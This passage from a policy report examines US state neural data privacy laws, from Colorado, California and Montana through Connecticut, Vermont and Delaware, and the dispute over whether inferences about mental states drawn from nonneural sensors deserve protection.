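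TechNet seems to have expected the law to cover products such as control wristbands, which read a user's intention to move. Its *SB 1223 Becker Neural data privacy. Request for Veto* (2024) argued that the bill should cover only technology capable of revealing complex thoughts, "not just intentions to move".

### Which requests reached the final texts

Colorado's enacted law contains most of what industry wanted on identification. Barko had asked the House committee to limit the definition of biological data to data that companies actually use to identify someone, and Kingman had asked for data used to "uniquely identify" a person. The final wording is slightly broader than either proposal because it includes data that a company only intends to use for identification and omits the word "uniquely".

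Meyer attributes the limit largely to "Big Tech lobbying" but does not describe how the lobbying worked. Kipp told Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that there had been back and forth with tech groups over the definition and that she wanted it to stay broad. The legislative record shows that L.001 followed the industry testimony and that Kipp moved L.002 ten days later, but it does not give her reasons.

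Colorado's legislature turned down the other requests. It kept the peripheral nervous system, which Kingman's January draft had left out. By March he had accepted its inclusion and was asking only for "direct measurement" of the peripheral nerves, but the Senate did not add that. The legislature also did not give the carmakers an exemption for safety systems or CCIA the later start date it had requested.

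California's exclusion for nonneural information addresses the trade groups' complaint about mice and cameras, though not in the words they had proposed. Becker did not add "direct measurement" or limit the bill to the brain. The trade groups kept opposing it, and TechNet's veto request defined neurotechnology as requiring "a direct connection" with the nervous system. Genser had told the senators in April that the bill already contained almost the same test.

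## Other states, and the argument over inferred mental data

By December 2026 six states had named neural data in their privacy laws. The four that followed Colorado and California did not simply copy their laws, and the Neurorights Foundation had a confirmed part in only one of the four, Montana's. Meanwhile, people who all want stronger privacy had also begun to disagree about inferred mental data, meaning conclusions about a person's mental state that a company draws from nonneural information, such as a face on camera. The foundation advises states to leave such data out of their neural data bills, but several scholars think this leaves most of the problem unaddressed.

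### Montana's genetic privacy law

Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, introduced Montana's SB 163 on January 15, 2025. It added "neurotechnology data" to the state's 2023 Genetic Information Privacy Act (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The Neurorights Foundation says it worked on neural data legislation in states including Montana, California and Colorado.

According to Privacy Daily's *Montana Could Soon Be 3rd State with Neural Data Privacy Law* (2025), the Montana Senate passed the bill unanimously in January, the House amended it and passed it 99 to 0, and the Senate accepted the amended bill 49 to 1 on April 3.

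The legislature's list of actions, reproduced in Plural Policy's *SB 163* (2025), shows that the bill went to Governor Greg Gianforte on April 22 and that he signed it on May 1. Cooley's *Montana on the Brain* (2025) instead reports that the bill became law on May 2 because ten days had passed without a signature or a veto. The law took effect on October 1, 2025.

The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising the Genetic Information Privacy Act* (2025) opens with findings that set out supporters' reasons. They repeat Colorado's point that users cannot choose what their recordings disclose. They also state that consumer devices generally "operate without regulation or data protection standards", which is close to what Genser told California's senators. Both claims are too strong, because Montana, like California, has a general privacy law.

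Montana's broad definition covers information that neurotechnology captures, information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, and "data associated with neural activity". It excludes nonneural information, and the statute itself lists examples, such as pupil dilation, that in California appear only in a committee analysis. A carmaker with a camera on the driver therefore has firmer legal protection in Montana than in California. Montana has no identification condition like Colorado's.

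The exclusion still leaves a small gap. It plainly covers a measurement of someone's pupils, but it does not mention a conclusion about mood that software draws from that measurement, which a court might call "data associated with neural activity". California's wording avoids this problem by excluding anything inferred from nonneural information.

The foundation describes SB 163 as the first US legislation to address "mental augmentation", which the act defines as improving cognition and behavior by directly recording or manipulating neural activity. The phrase appears only in the definition of neurotechnology, so the law neither restricts mental augmentation nor gives anyone a right to it.

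The rules on data are much stricter, at least on paper. A company needs express consent to collect neurotechnology data, and separate consent, naming the recipient, to pass it to a third party. It also needs express consent to sell the data, use it for marketing, or disclose it to the customer's employer or to a health, life or long-term care insurer. Customers can see their data, delete it and withdraw their consent, but they give up access and deletion if they agree in writing to join a clinical trial. Government agencies generally need a warrant or an investigative subpoena to search a consumer neurotechnology database.

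Most of these duties fall on an "entity", however, and the legislature did not update that definition. An entity is still an organization that sells consumer genetic tests or that collects, uses or analyzes genetic data. Read literally, the consent and deletion rules do not cover a headband maker that never handles DNA, even though the bill was about such companies. A court could avoid this result, because the definitions do not apply where the context "clearly indicates otherwise" and the findings discuss consumer neurotechnology at length. But a company could still argue that it is exempt, and the legislature could have prevented that argument by adding a few words. The limits on government searches do not depend on the definition of "entity".

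### Connecticut, Vermont and Delaware

Connecticut's SB 1295 came out of a wider revision of the state's privacy law led by Senator James Maroney. It passed the Senate 33 to 2 and the House 127 to 15, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it on June 24, 2025. The law defines neural data as any information from measuring the central nervous system, so it doesn't cover data from a wristband that reads signals at the muscles. Companies need consent to process neural data. The foundation says it neither helped draft the bill nor lobbied for it, but still presents Connecticut as a sign of its influence because, it says, the state was following California.

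Vermont passed two laws in 2026, and H.814 has the grander language but does much less than the other. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.814 (Act 101)* (2026) lists the foundation's medical director, Sean Pauzauskie, and its legal advisor, Ashley Collins, as witnesses. As introduced, the bill would have set enforceable privacy standards for neural data and barred devices from bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent. It would also have let individuals sue, according to Cooley (2026). The version the governor signed on May 18 contained none of these provisions. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) "recognizes" six rights, including freedom of thought and mental privacy, and gives an advisory council until January 15, 2027, to recommend protections.

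The binding law is S.71, a general privacy act that Vermont enacted about a month later. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that the act treats neural data as sensitive and, like Connecticut's law, covers only the central nervous system. It applies to any company that handles the sensitive data of at least 3,000 Vermonters a year, regardless of revenue. The company needs consent, and the processing must also be reasonably necessary for the purpose of collection. A headband maker with permission to score a customer's focus therefore cannot use the recordings for advertising on that permission alone. Lawyers will argue over whether a company can avoid this limit by listing advertising as a purpose from the start. The act takes effect in January 2028.

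On September 2, 2026, Delaware became the sixth state with a law on neural data when Governor Matt Meyer signed HB 380. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* reports that the bill adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data and lowers the law's main threshold from 35,000 consumers to 10,000. The bill also treats an inference as sensitive if it reveals anything on that list, which matters for the dispute over inferred mental data.

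| Law | Enacted | In force | Neurorights Foundation's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB24-1058 | April 2024 | August 2024 | Campaigned for it |
| California SB 1223 | September 2024 | January 2025 | Sponsored it |
| Montana SB 163 | May 2025 | October 2025 | Worked on it |
| Connecticut SB 1295 | June 2025 | July 2026 | None |
| Vermont S.71 | June 2026 | January 2028 | None known; testified on H.814 |
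| Delaware HB 380 | September 2026 | January 2027 | None known |

Minnesota, Illinois and Virginia also considered neural data bills. Minnesota legislators proposed a stand-alone law, two 2026 Illinois bills would have let individuals sue, and Virginia's HB654 would have classed neural data as biometric data. None of these bills is among the five state laws that Pluribus News counts in *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. The article, written while Delaware's bill awaited signature, names no other bill awaiting a governor's decision.

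### The workplace and Congress

On September 30, 2026, California added a different kind of law, a labor law called AB 1883. The bill was by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, and its sponsor was the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). It borrows SB 1223's definition of neural data but does not rely on notice or consent. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using an AI surveillance tool to collect employees' neural data, or to recognize or predict anyone's emotional state. The ban on recognizing or predicting emotional states applies regardless of which sensor the tool uses.

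Earlier versions of the bill were much broader, with limits on facial recognition and on inferring religion or disability. The legislature cut those limits and kept the ban on inferring emotions. Violations cost an employer up to $500 each. Tools that "ensure safety" remain legal, so a trucking firm can probably still monitor drivers for drowsiness.

Federal law has moved more slowly. When Newsom signed SB 1223 in September 2024, Genser called for federal and international law to follow. Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that two years later the country still had no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that treat neural data unfairly or deceptively, but only case by case. The MIND Act, a Senate bill of September 2025, would direct the commission to study neural data but would not itself regulate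 companies. It does not appear to have become law.

### The foundation's model for other states

The foundation set out a model for other states in a briefing note that appears to date from between late June and September 2025. It recommended that states with a general privacy law add neural data to that law's most protected tier. States without one should find the closest fit, such as a genetic privacy law, and give people the right to know how companies use their data, to delete it, and to opt out of its sale or sharing. The note lists Collins as the contact, at the email address of Genser's law firm, Perseus Strategies.

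The note recommends copying the definition of neural data from the American Medical Association (AMA), whose House of Delegates adopted Resolution 503 by consensus in June 2025. The AMA defines neural data as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system with neurotechnology, and excludes "data inferred from nonneural information". The resolution also commits the AMA to oppose any attempt to broaden the definition to include such data, which the AMA calls a distinct category with its own regulatory needs.

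The foundation presents this as the settled view of medicine and says every state medical society supported it. The doctors' view may be less independent than that suggests. The AMA's definition of neurotechnologies is word for word the same as the main part of the definition Montana had enacted a month earlier, so both probably came from the campaign's drafting. The definition is also broad, since it includes devices that merely "interpret" the nervous system's response to its surroundings. A camera with the right software might do that, so the definition depends on the exclusion to keep cameras out.

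The foundation leaves out inferred mental data for two reasons. It considers nonneural data from biosensors "much less sensitive" than neural data, and it expects strong bipartisan opposition to protecting such data because each kind of sensor has companies with an interest in keeping it unregulated. It also says that all four states with neural data laws at the time had considered and rejected the broader approach. California's and Montana's statutes do exclude inferred data. Colorado's and Connecticut's definitions contain no such exclusion, so they are weaker evidence for the foundation's claim.

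In *Mental privacy*, Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, the foundation's chair, argue that neural data is sensitive because consumer devices worn on the scalp can infer inner language, attention, emotion and sexual orientation, among other things. The evidence for inner language is poor, as the tests of EEG-to-text systems showed. The list also can't show that neural data is more sensitive than other data, because it doesn't cover how much a camera or a phone can infer about the same things.

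### The case for protecting inferences

The opposing case starts from the campaign's own aim. People object to a company knowing the voltage at a point on their scalp mainly because of what it might reveal about their mood, health or thoughts. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) treats neural data laws as attempts to protect the privacy of the mind and judges them by that aim. The foundation could hardly object to this standard, since it makes the same appeal to legislators.

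The next premise is that companies can learn about the mind without measuring nerves. Solove, a privacy scholar, argues that AI and large collections of data make it possible to learn a great deal about mental activity from nonneural data. The carmakers' drowsiness cameras are one example. Tiredness is probably one of the easier states to detect, and software meant to read emotions from faces may often be wrong. But someone can also lose a job because of a wrong inference, so the argument does not depend on the software being accurate.

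If both premises hold, a legal definition based only on the source of the data protects a conclusion drawn from one sensor but not the same conclusion drawn from another. This may also encourage companies to use the unregulated sensor, though that is a prediction, and no company is known to have switched for this reason.

Critics differ on the remedy. Solove considers neural data protection necessary but far from sufficient, and criticizes definitions limited to the central nervous system, like Connecticut's, as too narrow. He thinks lawmakers need to completely rethink how they regulate personal data. *Beyond neural data* (Pintarelli and Oxley, 2025) calls for protection against inferences about mental and health states across all technologies. Thomas Oxley runs Synchron, a brain implant maker with a commercial interest in rules that do not single out neurotechnology.

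Nita Farahany, a legal scholar, and her colleagues propose a wider category called cognitive biometric data, which would include many types of data from consumer or medical devices that a company can use to infer mental states. Her view may influence legislators because she chairs a study committee on mental privacy at the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*. It is hard to tell where the category ends. Typing speed can hint at mood, so the keystroke problem that industry raised in Colorado would be worse under this definition.

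José M. Muñoz, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) that the law should regulate what people do with the data. He says this would protect the people whose data it is without freezing basic research, which now has to cope with definitions that vary by state. He starts from the Chilean Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against EMOTIV, a case in which he contributed to a brief for the plaintiff, the former senator Guido Girardi. Girardi had bought a headset with a free license that gave him no access to his own recordings. The company kept them in its cloud and could share them for purposes he had never specifically approved. Girardi's complaint was about what EMOTIV did with the data, which fits Muñoz's argument, although a rule protecting all brain recordings would have helped Girardi too.

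### One stress score from two sensors

Suppose a company sells a wellness app that rates stress from 0 to 100. One version uses an EEG headband, and the other uses a phone camera that tracks the user's pupils and breathing. One customer of each version gets a score of 82, and the company wants to sell both scores to a life insurer. The table shows which rules would probably give each score special protection, leaving aside any protection as health data.

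| Rule | Score from the headband | Score from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| AMA definition, in a state that follows the foundation's model | Yes | No |
| California's consumer privacy law | Yes | No |
| Colorado, if neural data must meet the identification condition | No | No |
| Montana, if the company counts as an "entity" | Yes | Probably not |
| Connecticut and Vermont | Yes | Probably not |
| Farahany's cognitive biometric data | Yes | Yes |
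| California's AB 1883, if an employer uses the app on staff | Yes | Yes |

The critics are right about the score itself. The insurer learns the same thing about both customers and can charge both of them more, so it makes little sense to call the camera's 82 "much less sensitive" than the headband's.

The foundation has a better argument about the recordings behind the scores. The headband company may also hold months of raw EEG, and Cathy Kipp, the sponsor of Colorado's law, asked in Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) "what can you read from it five years from now". A rule that restricts only known uses could let the company stockpile recordings until someone finds a new use for them. Months of video would raise a similar worry, but people have a better idea of what video can reveal than of what EEG can.

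A rule based on use also depends heavily on which uses the legislature lists. Colorado's identification condition is such a rule, and on the more likely reading it gives the headband customer no special protection. A rule against selling stress scores to insurers would protect both customers. Montana already requires consent to disclose data to insurers, but only for genetic and neurotechnology data.

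AB 1883 combines the two approaches by banning both the collection of neural data and the inference of emotions. Delaware's law comes close for consumers. It lists neural data and, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), also protects inferences "used to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. The camera's score probably does not reveal neural data, since nobody measured any, but it might reveal a medical condition. The company would reply that ordinary stress is not a medical condition, and the customer's protection would depend on whether that is right.

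These two laws also weaken the foundation's political argument. AB 1883 passed its last Assembly vote 56 to 8, and Delaware's governor described support in the legislature as overwhelming. But neither was a neural data bill. One had union support and applies only at work, and the other protects inferences about every sensitive category. The foundation may still be right that a short neural data bill would fail if it also covered cameras and watches. It advises only against combining the two in one bill, and even the AMA's resolution leaves room for a separate law on inferences.
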